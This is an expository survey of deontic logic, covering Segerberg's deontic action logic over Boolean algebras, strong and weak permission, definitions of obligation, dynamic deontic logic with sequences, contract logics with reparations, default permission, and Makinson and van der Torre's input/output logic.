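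A ranking can be acyclic without being transitive. Parent and Benzmüller examine Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives. Some philosophers escape the paradox by denying that "better than" is transitive. Parent and Benzmüller argue that requiring only that the ranking be acyclic avoids the paradox, but requiring it to be an interval order does not.

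A ranking can also lack best worlds because its worlds get better without end. The rich donor of an earlier section ought to give more than n pounds, for every n. If each larger gift is better, no world is best, and she is obliged to give everything and to give nothing. Lewis rejected the assumption that there is always a best world and proposed instead that O(q/p) is true if there are no p-worlds, or if q is true at some p-world and at every p-world at least as good as that one.

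On Lewis's rule, the donor ought to give more than 100 pounds, because she does so at the world where she gives 101 and at every better world. The rule does not imply that she ought to give nothing. The obligatory propositions are those true at all but finitely many worlds, as in the algebra that no Kripke model could reproduce. When the ranking is total, transitive and limited, Lewis's rule agrees with Hansson's. Otherwise, it can avoid making everything obligatory but still fail to identify anything the agent may do. This happens in both examples, since the rule forbids the legislature from adopting any of the three plans and the donor from giving any exact sum.

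## Permission and prohibition in a Boolean algebra of actions

Every logic described so far, from SDL to the rankings of worlds, applies its operators to propositions. Segerberg (1982), in *A deontic logic of action*, returned to von Wright's original idea of applying permission (P) and prohibition (F) to actions. Unlike von Wright, he used different symbols for combining actions and for combining statements. He also took P and F as primitive, so that neither is the negation of the other. Logicians now call his system deontic action logic (DAL).

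DAL has two kinds of expression. Terms name actions, which Segerberg himself calls events, and formulas make statements about them. From simple actions such as driving and drinking we can build others:

- **Choice:** a + b is the action of doing a or b or both.
- **Joint performance:** a × b is the action of doing a and b together.
- **Complement:** −a is the action of doing anything other than a.
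- **Constants:** 0 is the impossible action, and 1 is the universal action, which an agent performs whatever she does.

The basic formulas are P(a), F(a) and a = b, where a = b means that a and b are the same action. *Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example −parking = driving. The usual connectives combine formulas, so ¬P(driving × drinking) is a formula. P(P(a)) is not a formula here or in von Wright's 1951 system.

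### Outcomes and the three axioms

A model consists of a set of possible outcomes and two parts of it that do not overlap, the legal outcomes and the illegal ones. Some outcomes may be neither. Each action is the set of outcomes it can have, so choice is union, joint performance is intersection, and complement is complement in the set of all outcomes. The truth clauses are short:

- a = b is true if a and b have the same outcomes.
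- P(a) is true if every outcome of a is legal.
- F(a) is true if every outcome of a is illegal.

Besides axioms for Boolean algebra, identity and propositional logic, DAL has three deontic axioms:

- **D1:** F(a + b) ↔ (F(a) ∧ F(b))
- **D2:** P(a + b) ↔ (P(a) ∧ P(b))
- **D3:** (P(a) ∧ F(a)) ↔ a = 0

D1 and D2 hold because a union is included in a set exactly when both its parts are. D3 holds because no outcome is both legal and illegal, so only an action without outcomes can be both permitted and forbidden. The impossible action is both, because the empty set is included in every set.

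The axioms make the permitted actions an ideal. If a and b are permitted, so is a + b, by D2. Suppose that a is permitted and c ≤ a, which means that c is a more specific way of doing a. Then a = a + c, so a + c is permitted, and c is permitted by D2. The same argument, with D1 in place of D2, shows that the forbidden actions form an ideal. By D3, 0 is the only action in both ideals.

### Driving and drinking

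Castro and Kulicki draw the algebra generated by two simple actions, driving and drinking. It has four atoms: driving and drinking, driving without drinking, drinking without driving, and doing neither. Every action is a union of these atoms, so there are 16 actions. Suppose a code forbids only the atom "driving and drinking" and permits the other three.

| Status | Number | Actions |
|---|---|---|
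| Both permitted and forbidden | 1 | The impossible action |
| Permitted only | 7 | Driving without drinking; drinking without driving; doing neither; not driving; not drinking; doing exactly one of the two; not doing both |
| Forbidden only | 1 | Driving and drinking |
| Neither | 7 | Driving; drinking; driving or drinking; driving or not drinking; drinking or not driving; doing both or neither; the universal action |

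Eight actions are therefore permitted and two are forbidden. Driving is neither, because one of its atoms is legal and the other is illegal. Seven actions have no status even if each atom has a single outcome, so that every outcome is legal or illegal. The next section discusses whether a logic should fill such gaps.

In a finite algebra, each ideal has a largest member. Here the largest permitted action is "not doing both", and the largest forbidden action is "driving and drinking". An action is permitted exactly when it lies below the first and forbidden exactly when it lies below the second, so these two actions determine the whole table. Checking a permission therefore means checking an entailment in propositional logic, without listing the actions.

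### Free choice and its price

The left-to-right direction of D2 is the free choice principle, which makes SDL inconsistent when added to it. The derivation of the inconsistency relies on the step from "p is permitted" to "p or q is permitted". That step fails in DAL because if an action is permitted, so are all actions below it in the order, but not necessarily those above it. Under the code above, not driving is permitted, but "drinking or not driving" is not.

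The cookie argument, on the other hand, is valid in DAL, so permission to have a cookie implies permission to have one and burn down the house. Areces and colleagues give a similar case, in which permission to smoke implies permission to smoke and kill. They reply that P expresses strong permission. On that reading, the inference is harmless because its premise is false. Some ways of smoking include a murder, so smoking is not strongly permitted.

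A serious drawback of this reply is that almost no ordinary action is strongly permitted. Suppose that a is permitted and b is forbidden. Then a × b lies below both, so it belongs to both ideals, and by D3 it is the impossible action. An action can therefore be strongly permitted only if it cannot be combined with any forbidden action. Since a person can hum while committing burglary, a code that forbids burglary cannot strongly permit humming. It can strongly permit humming without burgling, but a full statement of what people may do would have to repeat the rest of the code as a list of exceptions.

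DAL can also express weak permission, as ¬F(a). An action is weakly permitted if at least one of its outcomes is not illegal.

| | Strong permission, P(a) | Weak permission, ¬F(a) |
|---|---|---|
| "a or b" is permitted when | Both are | At least one is |
| Permission passes | From an action to its more specific forms | From an action to its more general forms |
| Driving is permitted | No | Yes |
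| Permitted actions in the example | 8 | 14 |

The first row for weak permission is von Wright's principle of deontic distribution, which follows from D1 by negating both sides. His principle and free choice can therefore both hold in one logic, as laws about different kinds of permission. But neither kind matches what a host means when he tells a guest "you may drive home". He means more than that some way of driving home would be legal, but he doesn't mean that she may drive however drunk she is.

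Downward inheritance is an advantage for prohibition. If killing is forbidden, DAL implies that killing gently is also forbidden, which does not follow in a logic without inheritance.

Strong permission implies weak permission for every action except 0, the impossible action, which is both permitted and forbidden. Segerberg notes that anyone who dislikes this can define a new permission as P(a) ∧ a ≠ 0. Free choice then fails when one of the options is 0, because a = a + 0, so if a is permitted in the new sense, "a or 0" is too, but 0 is not.

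### Attempts to lower the price

One defence of strong permission is that ordinary statements of permission are incomplete. A host who tells a guest that she may order the vegetarian meal means that she may order it and pay for it. In 1996, Frank Dignum, John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa added the missing part to the formula. In their logic, a permission can apply to an action performed in a context, which specifies the other actions that may safely accompany it. Every way of doing the action within that context must then be legal. This allows a code to permit humming when it is combined with suitable other actions, but someone must still specify those actions.

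It also describes some choices oddly. Suppose that Jane may drive to work in either her Volvo or her BMW. She must be sober to drive either one, but this does not seem to turn her choice into one between driving the Volvo sober and driving the BMW sober. People often have a free choice between actions that they could also perform illegally.

Dong (2017), in *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning*, keeps strong permission and changes the logic of actions. She quotes a later remark by von Wright that permission is a freedom to choose among all the alternatives that the permitted thing covers. The difficulty is deciding which alternatives those are. Dong's calculus is substructural, meaning that it lacks some of classical logic's rules for handling premises. It omits weakening, which allows any further premise to be added to a valid argument and would turn "this is a licensed way of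 eating a cookie" into "this, together with arson, is a licensed way of eating a cookie". Without weakening, the calculus also loses many inferences in which the added action is harmless, so Dong considers weaker rules that would restore some of them.

Alternative semantics, which comes from linguistics, changes the meaning of "or" instead. On this approach, a disjunction introduces a set of options and doesn't merge them into a single proposition. Mandy Simons applied the idea to permission in 2005, and a later logic combines it with Segerberg's actions. Each action still has a set of outcomes, but it also has a set of alternatives:

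- A simple action has one alternative, the set of all its outcomes.
- a + b has the alternatives of a and the alternatives of b.
- a × b has every intersection of an alternative of a with an alternative of b. "Wine or beer, and pasta or sushi" therefore has four.
- −a has one alternative, which contains every outcome that is not an outcome of a.

An action is permitted if each of its alternatives contains at least one legal outcome. Free choice is valid because every alternative of a + b meets this condition exactly when every alternative of a and every alternative of b does. But permission for a no longer implies permission for a × b. In the example, driving is permitted because its single alternative contains the legal outcome of driving sober. "Driving drunk or driving sober" has the same outcomes as driving but two alternatives, and it is not permitted because the first alternative contains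 no legal outcome.

The logic must therefore distinguish actions that a Boolean algebra treats as identical. For example, −−(a + b) differs from a + b because it has only one alternative, so it is permitted as long as a or b has a legal outcome. This logic fits the way people talk about choices better than DAL does, and it gives Jane her choice of cars. But any action described without "or" is permitted if there is at least one legal way of doing it. If Jane wants to know whether a particular way of driving is legal, she has to ask about that more specific action, whereas strong permission to drive would already guarantee that it is.

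### Completeness through Stone's theorem

Segerberg proves that the axioms are complete, meaning that if a formula A is true in every model where certain premises are true, A can be derived from those premises using the axioms. He does this by constructing, for any A that cannot be derived, a model where the premises are true and A is false.

1. **A maximal set.** By Lindenbaum's lemma, the premises belong to some maximal consistent set Σ that does not contain A.
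2. **An algebra.** Let the terms a and b stand for the same element if Σ contains a = b. The elements form a Boolean algebra. Those for which Σ contains P(a) form an ideal, as do those for which it contains F(a), and by D3 the two ideals share only 0.
3. **Outcomes.** The outcomes of the model are the ultrafilters of this algebra. By Stone's theorem, as in the completeness proof for SDL, each action corresponds to the set of ultrafilters that contain it.
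4. **Legality.** An ultrafilter is legal if it contains a permitted action and illegal if it contains a forbidden one. It cannot be both, because it would then also contain the joint performance of the two actions, which is 0, and no ultrafilter contains 0.

Segerberg has to use all the equations in Σ, not only those the logic proves, because an equation such as −parking = driving is true in some models and false in others.

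We must still check that the truth clauses give the right results, so that Σ contains P(a) exactly when every ultrafilter containing a is legal. If Σ contains P(a), then a is itself a permitted action, so every ultrafilter containing a is legal. Conversely, suppose that every ultrafilter containing a also contains some permitted action. Different ultrafilters may contain different permitted actions, possibly infinitely many in total. But Stone's space of ultrafilters is compact, so there are finitely many permitted actions b₁, ..., bₙ such that every ultrafilter containing a contains at least one of them. Each of these ultrafilters therefore contains b₁ + ... + bₙ, and so a ≤ b₁ + ... + bₙ. This sum is permitted because an ideal is closed under +, and a is then permitted because an ideal is downward closed. The argument for F is the same.

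Compactness matters only because Segerberg allows infinitely many simple actions. If there are only finitely many, the algebra has one atom for each ultrafilter, and the atoms can serve as outcomes. Castro and Kulicki say that finite algebras seem sufficient and are much easier to use.

### Two algebras and the maps between them

In Segerberg's algebras, a formula is either true or false. Areces and colleagues instead give formulas their own Boolean algebra. Their deontic action algebra consists of this algebra, a Boolean algebra of actions, and two maps, P and F, from actions to formulas. A further operation maps two actions to the formula expressing that they are identical. The three deontic axioms become equations, such as P(a + b) = P(a) ∧ P(b).

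P(a) can now have a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the elements of the second algebra are sets of countries, P(a) can be the set of countries whose laws permit a, and P(a) = 1 means that every country permits a. The actions for which P(a) = 1 again form an ideal, as do those for which F(a) = 1, and only the impossible action belongs to both. In the extreme case that Areces and colleagues call "deontic heaven", every action is permitted and only the impossible one is forbidden, while in "deontic hell" every action is forbidden and only the impossible one is permitted.

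Algebraic completeness is as easy to prove for these structures as for SDL. Areces and colleagues then use Stone's theorem to turn abstract algebras into algebras of sets, which correspond to Segerberg's models.

The second algebra can also include ordinary facts. DAL has no letters for propositions, so it cannot express the rule that nobody may drive without a licence. If we add a letter for "you have a licence", the rule becomes ¬(¬licence ∧ P(driving)).

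Areces and colleagues also apply the extended logic to a case where there is a fence, under the rules that forbid fences but require any fence to be white. They let the elements of the first algebra include things like "there is a fence", and write the fact that there is one as fenced = 1. With O(a) defined as F(−a), the two rules and this fact are consistent, unlike their direct translations into SDL. But if fenced = 1 and fenced is forbidden, then 1 is forbidden, and so is every element of the algebra, since they are all below 1. The model is a deontic hell, where it is obligatory for the fence to be white and also obligatory for it not to be, so it gives no guidance on what colour to paint the fence. The rankings of the previous section do give guidance, because a white fence can rank above a brown one even though both break the first rule.

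### Heyting algebras

Because the two algebras are separate, it is possible to change one and keep the other. Areces and colleagues try Heyting algebras, which differ from Boolean algebras in that a + −a need not be 1. In a Heyting algebra, −a is the largest element incompatible with a. The simplest non-Boolean example has three elements, 0 < ½ < 1. Only 0 is incompatible with ½, so −½ = 0 and ½ + −½ = ½. Heyting algebras interpret constructive logic, in which a statement counts as true only when there is proof or evidence for it.

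The first variant uses a Heyting algebra for formulas. Suppose that John is forbidden to drive if he has no licence, and that he is not forbidden to drive. In classical logic it follows that he has a licence. Areces and colleagues find this conclusion unwarranted, because he may not be forbidden for some other reason, such as an emergency in which he must drive to save a life. In their model, "John has a licence" has the value ½ and F(driving) the value 0, so both premises have the value 1 but the conclusion does not.

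The model shows that the premises provide no positive evidence that John has a licence, but it does not represent the emergency. In constructive logic, the two premises still imply that it is not the case that John has no licence, so they rule out an unlicensed John who may drive in an emergency. Describing that case would require an exception to the first premise.

This variant also separates "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" from "everything is either permitted or forbidden", which are equivalent in classical logic.

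The second variant uses a Heyting algebra for actions and keeps classical logic for formulas. Areces and colleagues motivate it with automated planning, where a robot needs a plan, a sequence of concrete steps, to perform an action. Here −a is a method for turning any plan for a into a plan for the impossible action, rather than the action of doing something other than a. Such a method would show that a cannot be done. The robot may have neither a plan for a nor such a method, so a + −a = 1 can fail. P(a) means that plans for carrying out a are permitted.

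With this change, free choice still implies that permission for an action covers every way of doing it. The cookie argument uses the equation a = (a × b) + (a × −b), which can fail in a Heyting algebra. But a = a + (a × b) is still a law, and together with D2 it is enough to derive P(a × b) from P(a). Permitted actions therefore form an ideal in every variant.

A third variant uses Heyting algebras on both sides. Areces and colleagues illustrate it with an office-cleaning robot that cannot always establish from its sensors either that there is a doorway ahead or that there is none. The robot may also have no plan for moving forward. If a sign in the corridor prohibits crossing a certain doorway, the robot may be unable to establish whether moving forward is forbidden. The logic can represent all three gaps, and like the other variants it has a sound and complete set of axioms. It does not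 determine what the robot should do when it cannot establish whether moving forward is forbidden.

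## Defining obligation for actions, and adding sequence

Segerberg's deontic action logic (DAL) can leave an action neither permitted nor forbidden. Under the code that forbids only driving and drinking together, seven of the 16 actions have neither status. The legal principle of closure fills such gaps by permitting whatever is not forbidden. DAL does not imply closure, which is why Segerberg called it "basic open deontic logic".

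Closure cannot apply to every action, only to some smaller class. If it applied to every action, the universal action would be either permitted or forbidden. Since every action lies below the universal one, either everything would be permitted or everything would be forbidden.

### Which actions to close

Segerberg suggested the simple actions, so that F(a) ∨ P(a) holds whenever a is a single letter. Castro and Kulicki show what goes wrong, using driving and smoking as the simple actions:

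1. Driving is permitted. Assumption.
2. Driving while smoking is permitted. From 1, because it is a more specific way of driving.
3. If smoking were forbidden, driving while smoking would be forbidden too. By axiom D3 it would then be impossible.
4. People can smoke while driving, so smoking is not forbidden.
5. Smoking is permitted. From 4, by closure.

Permission therefore spreads from driving to every simple action that someone can perform while driving. Any two compatible simple actions have the same status, so a code that permits driving and permits drinking cannot forbid doing both together.

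An older family of systems has the same defect. Kalinowski in 1953 and Fisher in 1961 gave each simple action one of three values (good, neutral or bad) and computed the value of a compound action from a table. Good and neutral actions are permitted, and the table never makes a combination of them bad, so drunk driving is permitted if driving and drinking each are. Kulicki and Trypuz, in *How to build a deontic action logic*, sketch a version with four values, but it changes only the results of combining good with bad, so the defect remains.

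It is better to apply closure to the atoms, the fully specified actions, so that each one is either permitted or forbidden. The argument about smoking then no longer applies, because two different atoms can never happen together. The driving code already meets this condition, with three atoms permitted and one forbidden. Driving itself is still neither permitted nor forbidden, which seems right, since whether someone may drive depends on whether she is drinking.

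Closing the atoms requires a finite list of simple actions, as in the logic Castro and Maibaum introduced in *Deontic action logic, atomic boolean algebras and fault-tolerance* (2009). Segerberg allowed an infinite list, so his algebra may have no atoms. Requiring every outcome in his models to be legal or illegal adds no theorems, because his terms cannot single out one outcome.

Trypuz and Kulicki (2009), in *A systematics of deontic action logics based on Boolean algebra*, gave axioms and models for six systems, which differ in what they close:

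| System | What it adds to Segerberg's axioms |
|---|---|
| DAL0 | Nothing |
| DAL1 | Closure for simple actions |
| DAL2 | Closure for simple actions and for doing none of them |
| DAL3 | Closure for simple actions; the agent always performs at least one |
| DAL4 | Closure for atoms |
| DAL5 | Closure for atoms; the agent always performs at least one simple action |

In DAL1, DAL2 and DAL3, compatible simple actions must share a status. In DAL5, Castro and Maibaum's logic, "doing neither" is impossible, so the driving example has three atoms and only eight actions. An agent who does nothing has to perform a special simple action called "skip".

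Closure for atoms depends on the vocabulary. If no letter represents speed, the atom "driving without drinking" covers sober driving at any speed, and the code must permit all of it or forbid all of it. Castro and Kulicki suggest allowing each atom at most one outcome. This prevents an atom from mixing legal and illegal outcomes, but only by assuming that the vocabulary already covers everything that matters legally.

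### Four definitions of obligation

DAL has no primitive operator for obligation. Castro and Kulicki compare four ways to add one, and the four give different results even on the small driving code.

| "a is obligatory" means | Obligatory actions in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| −a is forbidden | 2: not doing both; the universal action | Ross's paradox |
| −a is not permitted | 8: all the permitted actions, including the impossible one | Some ways of doing a forbidden action are obligatory |
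| a is permitted and −a is forbidden | 1: not doing both | At most one action is ever obligatory |
| Every outcome of a is required | Depends on the required outcomes | Alternatives to an obligatory action need not be forbidden |

Under the first definition, obligatory actions form a filter, as obligatory propositions do in SDL, so an obligation to mail a letter still implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. An obligatory action may also have illegal outcomes. For instance, the universal action in the example is obligatory, although one way to perform it is to drive drunk.

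The second definition is much worse. It makes "driving without drinking" and "drinking without driving" both obligatory, although nobody can do both. It also produces a new version of the gentle murder puzzle. Suppose all killing is forbidden. One alternative to killing gently is killing brutally, so "not killing gently" has an illegal outcome and is not permitted. Killing gently is therefore obligatory, even though it is also forbidden. This follows from the prohibition alone, without the premise in Forrester's puzzle that Doe does kill his mother.

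Defining a as obligatory when a is permitted and −a is forbidden blocks Ross's paradox, because "mail or burn" is not permitted. But the definition allows at most one obligatory action. If a and b are both obligatory, then a × −b is permitted, because it lies below a, and forbidden, because it lies below −b, so it is impossible. By the same argument, b × −a is impossible, so a = b. The one obligatory action consists of exactly the legal outcomes, and if any outcome is neither legal nor illegal, nothing is obligatory. Someone who must post a letter and water the plants therefore has a single duty to do both, and she fulfills no duty if she only posts the letter.

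The fourth definition, which Castro and Kulicki credit to Trypuz and Kulicki, adds a set of required outcomes to the model. An action is obligatory if all its outcomes belong to that set. If all the required outcomes are legal, every obligatory action is permitted. If a and b are both obligatory, so is a × b. Castro and Kulicki also state that the impossible action is never obligatory, but their truth clause makes it always obligatory, because it has no outcomes and the empty set is included in every set.

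Kulicki and Trypuz instead treat O as primitive and give it three axioms: if two actions are each obligatory, doing both is obligatory; the impossible action is not obligatory; and whatever is obligatory is permitted. These axioms allow several obligations at once and do not imply Ross's paradox, but they connect O too loosely to F. For example, "not driving" could be obligatory while sober driving is permitted, so a sober driver would breach a duty by doing something permitted.

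### Adding sequence

DAL can express a ban on drinking while driving, but it has no term for drinking first and driving afterwards. In dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about programs, a ; b means "a and then b". Dynamic logic also has two operators for the results of an action. [a]p means that p is true after every execution of a, and ⟨a⟩p means that p is true after at least one.

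John-Jules Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, looks back on the system he built from these operators in 1988. Like Anderson, he adds a constant V, "there is a violation". The three deontic operators are then definable:

- Fa = [a]V: a is forbidden if every execution of it ends in a violation.
- Pa = ¬Fa: a is permitted if at least one execution does not.
- Oa = F(−a): a is obligatory if its complement is forbidden.

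This P is weak permission, and this O is the first of the four definitions above, so Ross's paradox arises again. One could instead call an action forbidden if at least one execution of it ends in a violation. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* finds implausible theorems on both readings. The second reading would forbid all driving, because some people drive drunk.

For sequences, Meyer's definition gives F(a ; b) ↔ [a]Fb. For example, drinking and then driving is forbidden exactly when driving is forbidden after any drinking. Neither drinking nor driving has to be forbidden at the start.

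Obligatory sequences are harder, because O needs a complement. Suppose a borrower must fill the tank (a) and then return the car (b). She can fail by not filling the tank, or by filling it and then not returning the car. Meyer therefore sets −(a ; b) = −a + (a ; −b), and derives:

1. O(a ; b) = F(−a + (a ; −b)). By the definition of O.
2. This is equivalent to F(−a) ∧ F(a ; −b). A choice is forbidden when both options are.
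3. This is equivalent to Oa ∧ [a]Ob. By the law for forbidden sequences.

So she must fill the tank, and once she has filled it she must return the car. Another proposal, −(a ; b) = −a ; −b, is easier to compute with, but it implies that the borrower breaks her obligation only if she omits both steps. A third defines −a as all transitions between states except those of a. Kulicki and Trypuz object that this includes far more than the agent's alternatives, and it makes the logic undecidable. Jan Broersen restricts this definition to transitions to states the agent can reach from the present one.

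Sequence also helps with Chisholm's puzzle, because it separates three cases that the original wording does not distinguish. The second duty may fall before, after, or at the same time as the first action. Meyer reports that his logic can represent all three if each norm has its own violation constant. But his logic cannot express Chisholm's fourth sentence, that Jones does not go, because dynamic logic describes what would follow if somebody acted, not whether anybody does.

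### Two objections

Ron van der Meyden pointed out in 1996 that Meyer's logic implies ⟨a⟩Pb → P(a ; b). Under this formula, if it is possible to shoot the president and then be permitted to remain silent, it is permitted to shoot the president and then remain silent. This follows because a sequence is permitted whenever it can end in a state where V is false, even if a violation occurred on the way.

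Broersen replies that Meyer's norms are "goal-oriented" and that we also need "process-oriented" norms, which depend on what happens during the action. Van der Meyden's own models already work this way. They mark single transitions as permitted, or "green", and a sequence is green if every step is green. The shot is not green, so the sequence is not permitted, however harmless the later steps are. A good result does not make up for a forbidden step either. If breaking a window is the only way to reach a trapped child, the rescue is permitted only if the code permits breaking the window in that situation.

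If violations persist under Meyer's definition, so that V stays true once the president is dead, then opening a door afterwards is forbidden because it ends in a violation. In 1994, Frank Dignum, Meyer and Roel Wieringa avoided this by comparing the states before and after an action. An action that introduces a violation is a deterioration, one that removes a violation is an improvement, and opening the door is neither.

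A second objection, from 2008, concerns what an agent ought to do after a violation. Castro and Kulicki consider it the more serious of the two. In Meyer's algebra, *a* stands for every course of events that begins with *a*, including *a* followed by *b*.

1. Fa. Assumption.
2. a = a + (a ; b). By Meyer's algebra, for any b.
3. F(a ; b). From 1 and 2, because a choice is forbidden only if both options are.
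4. [a]Fb. From 3.
5. [a]O(c × −c). From 4, taking b to be the universal action, the complement of c × −c.

So after any forbidden action, the agent ought to do something impossible. Since line 4 holds for every b, everything is both forbidden and obligatory, and contrary-to-duty obligations become useless.

Meyer answers that his logic does not allow the substitution behind line 3. For the action a, the check for a violation comes right after the first step, but for a ; b it comes after the second. The two sides of line 2 therefore cover the same courses of events but differ in when the check takes place. This blocks the proof, but it also makes ordinary laws of dynamic logic fail, including [a + b]p ↔ [a]p ∧ [b]p. If b is −a, every course of events begins with a or with b, so "a or −a" is complete before anything has happened, and [a + −a]p means only that p is true now. If a clock advances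 by one minute whatever the agent does, and p states the later time, then [a]p and [−a]p are both true while p is still false. Meyer adds that later authors often avoid these complications by negating only simple actions.

### Contracts with penalties

Prisacariu and Schneider (2012) designed a logic for contracts that handles violations explicitly. Its actions form a synchronous Kleene algebra, which has choice, joint performance and sequence but no primitive complement. It also has no universal action, and 1 instead means doing nothing. The logic computes an action's complement by first rewriting the action as a choice between possible first steps, each with its own continuation, and then applying Meyer's rule for failing to complete a sequence.

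Every obligation and prohibition has a reparation C, a further norm that comes into force if someone breaks the first. For example, a rental contract can require the customer to return the car, or else pay a fee, or else give up the deposit. If C is a contradiction, the obligation is absolute, because a breach would have to lead to a state where the contradiction is true, and no such state exists. Castro and Kulicki therefore read absolute obligation as necessity. To represent a duty that people can break without penalty, the drafter has to supply a reparation that is trivially true.

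In this logic, an obligation to mail a letter does not imply an obligation to mail it or burn it, and whatever is obligatory is permitted. Permission for an action no longer automatically covers doing it together with another action, so the cookie argument fails too. But Kulicki and Trypuz note that a sequence is forbidden only if both of its parts are. A contract that forbids drinking and then driving must therefore forbid drinking as well. They mention a weaker law that requires at least one part to be forbidden, but even that is too strong for this example. Meyer's law for forbidden sequences handles it better.

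### Specifying faults and proving theorems

Castro and Maibaum designed their logic mainly for fault-tolerant software, which must keep working when something goes wrong. Permitted actions represent the system's normal behaviour, and forbidden actions represent its faults. In an example from Areces and colleagues, the specification forbids reading and writing the same memory location at once, because doing so could leave the system inconsistent. Just as a logic in which obligations are always fulfilled cannot describe a broken promise, a specification that made this fault impossible could not describe how the system recovers from it.

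The logic includes Meyer's operator [a]p but does not use it to define permission. A model separately specifies the transitions permitted in each state, so a fault remains a fault however well the system recovers. The complement of an action covers only what can happen from the current state, as Broersen recommended.

In *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies*, Castro and Maibaum (2014) improved a theorem prover for this logic. To prove a formula, the prover assumes its negation and searches for a contradiction. Whenever the assumptions require some execution of an action, it opens one branch for each atom below that action. The original formula is valid if every branch contains a contradiction, and any branch that remains open usually provides a countermodel.

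When the vocabulary of actions is finite, the validity of an inference can depend on how many actions it contains. If driving is the only simple action, it is also the universal action, so permission to drive implies permission to do anything. Adding drinking to the vocabulary makes that inference invalid. Castro and Maibaum prove that one can calculate, for any formula, a vocabulary size such that if the formula is valid at that size, it is valid for every larger vocabulary.

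They also prove that the method needs only polynomial space, the same bound as for SDL, whereas most dynamic logics with Boolean operations on actions are complete for exponential time. This memory bound does not guarantee speed, because twenty simple actions have more than a million atoms and a proof may have to examine a great many of them one after another.

### Permission by default

Closure for atoms settles every case permanently. An autonomous car might need more tentative conclusions, because it may not know all the norms that apply and new ones can appear as it drives. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (Castro, Cassano and colleagues, 2019) adds default rules to DAL for this purpose. The rule P(a / b) means that if a is permitted, and permission for b is consistent with everything else, then b is permitted too. Similar rules cover prohibition.

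In one example, driving along the road is permitted, and a default extends the permission to overtaking. It follows that the car may do either. If we add the premise that overtaking is not permitted because of roadworks, the default no longer applies and the conclusion doesn't follow. In algebraic terms, a default enlarges the ideal of permitted actions or the ideal of forbidden ones, provided the two still share only the impossible action and no premise denies the new permission or prohibition. Applying defaults always produces at least one stable pair of ideals, called an extension.

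The example's premises also make overtaking the exact complement of driving along the road, so everything the car can do falls under one or the other. With the default, a single rule about overtaking leads to permission for both, and therefore for every action available to the car.

Defaults can also conflict. If one default would permit overtaking and another would forbid it, applying either one can block the other, so there are two extensions. Castro and colleagues count a conclusion as derivable if at least one extension supports it. The car can then derive both that overtaking is permitted and that it is forbidden, each from a different extension, and it needs a further rule to choose between them.

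## Norms as a relation on a Boolean algebra

Default rules and most clauses in contracts and statutes have the form "if this, then that". Input/output logic treats every norm as a rule of this kind, not as a formula that could be true or false.

Jørgensen's dilemma, which the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised in the late 1930s, is the motive for treating norms as a relation on a Boolean algebra. An inference is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. A borrower can obey or ignore the instruction "return the car and the key by noon", but the instruction is neither true nor false. It therefore seems that no norm can follow from another, yet anyone would infer from this instruction that the key must be back by noon.

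In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) complain that most deontic logicians ignored the problem that norms have no truth values. They negated norms, joined them with "and" and "or", and gave them truth values at worlds in Kripke models. One can defend this practice by reading Op as a report that some code requires p, since a report can be true. Makinson and van der Torre instead keep norms and reports separate. They represent a norm as a pair (a, x), where the condition a and the requirement x are ordinary propositions, and a code G as a set of such pairs. The pairs have no truth values and cannot be negated or combined, but the report that G requires x, given certain facts, is true or false. Logic only prepares the facts for the code and unpacks the result, a role they compare to that of a "secretarial assistant".

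### Four ways to compute duties

The simplest operation, out₁, has three steps:

1. Take everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Collect the requirement of every norm whose condition is among these consequences.
3. Take everything that follows from the collected requirements.

Three rules characterise the pairs (a, x) where x is an output for a:

- **Strengthening the input:** from (a, x), infer (b, x) if b entails a.
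- **Weakening the output:** from (a, x), infer (a, y) if x entails y.
- **Conjoining outputs:** from (a, x) and (a, y), infer (a, x ∧ y).

Stronger operations add one or both of two further rules:

- **Reasoning by cases:** from (a, x) and (b, x), infer (a ∨ b, x).
- **Reusing outputs:** from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), infer (a, y).

Suppose a car rental contract contains the norms (late, phone), (damaged, phone) and (phone, number). A customer who is late or has damaged the car must phone the office, and a customer who phones must give her booking number. The table shows her duties when the facts establish that she is late, and when they establish only that she is late or has damaged the car.

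| Operation | Added rules | Late | Late or damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| out₁ | None | Phone | None |
| out₂ | Cases | Phone | Phone |
| out₃ | Reuse | Phone, give number | None |
| out₄ | Cases and reuse | Phone, give number | Phone, give number |

Under out₁ and out₃, "late or damaged" triggers no duty, because it entails neither "late" nor "damaged". Under out₂, she need not give her number, because the facts don't establish that she phones. Reuse, which is deontic detachment, treats the duty to phone as if she had fulfilled it. Factual detachment holds in all four operations.

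None of the operations automatically returns its input. Hansson's semantics made O(k/k) trivially true in the gentle murder case, but here (k, k) is an output only if it follows from the code. Makinson and van der Torre also consider adding every pair (a, a). Combined with reasoning by cases, this reduces each norm (a, x) to the ordinary statement a → x, so a broken norm contradicts the facts.

### Violations

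The surgeon's three norms become (⊤, s), (s, t) and (¬s, ¬t), where s means she operates and t means she tells the patient. Suppose she does not operate. Then out₁ yields s and ¬t, the combination for which Carmo and Jones needed two different operators. With out₃, the duty to operate also triggers the duty to tell the patient, so the output contains both t and ¬t, and therefore everything.

Makinson and van der Torre borrow their remedy from the logic of belief change: they take the maximal subsets of the code whose output is consistent with the facts. Any subset that contains (⊤, s) has s in its output, which contradicts ¬s. The only maximal subset therefore consists of the other two norms, and its output is ¬t. The violated duty is missing from this output, but its norm is still in the code, so a program can detect the violation by comparing the output with the code.

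Makinson and van der Torre themselves point out weaknesses in the method. One is that equivalent wordings of a code can impose different duties. Suppose a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have a fence and a warning sign if it does have a dog. When the cottage has a dog, the method drops the general prohibition and requires the fence and the sign. If the drafter splits the prohibition into two norms, "no fence" and "no dog", the method produces two maximal subsets, one requiring that there be no fence and the other requiring a fence and a sign.

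If the code contains only the general prohibition, the method discards the whole prohibition, so a cottage with a dog may have a fence. Splitting the prohibition beforehand would preserve "no fence". Makinson and van der Torre remark that such preprocessing "looks suspiciously like hacking". The same step created two rival answers when the code also required a fence.

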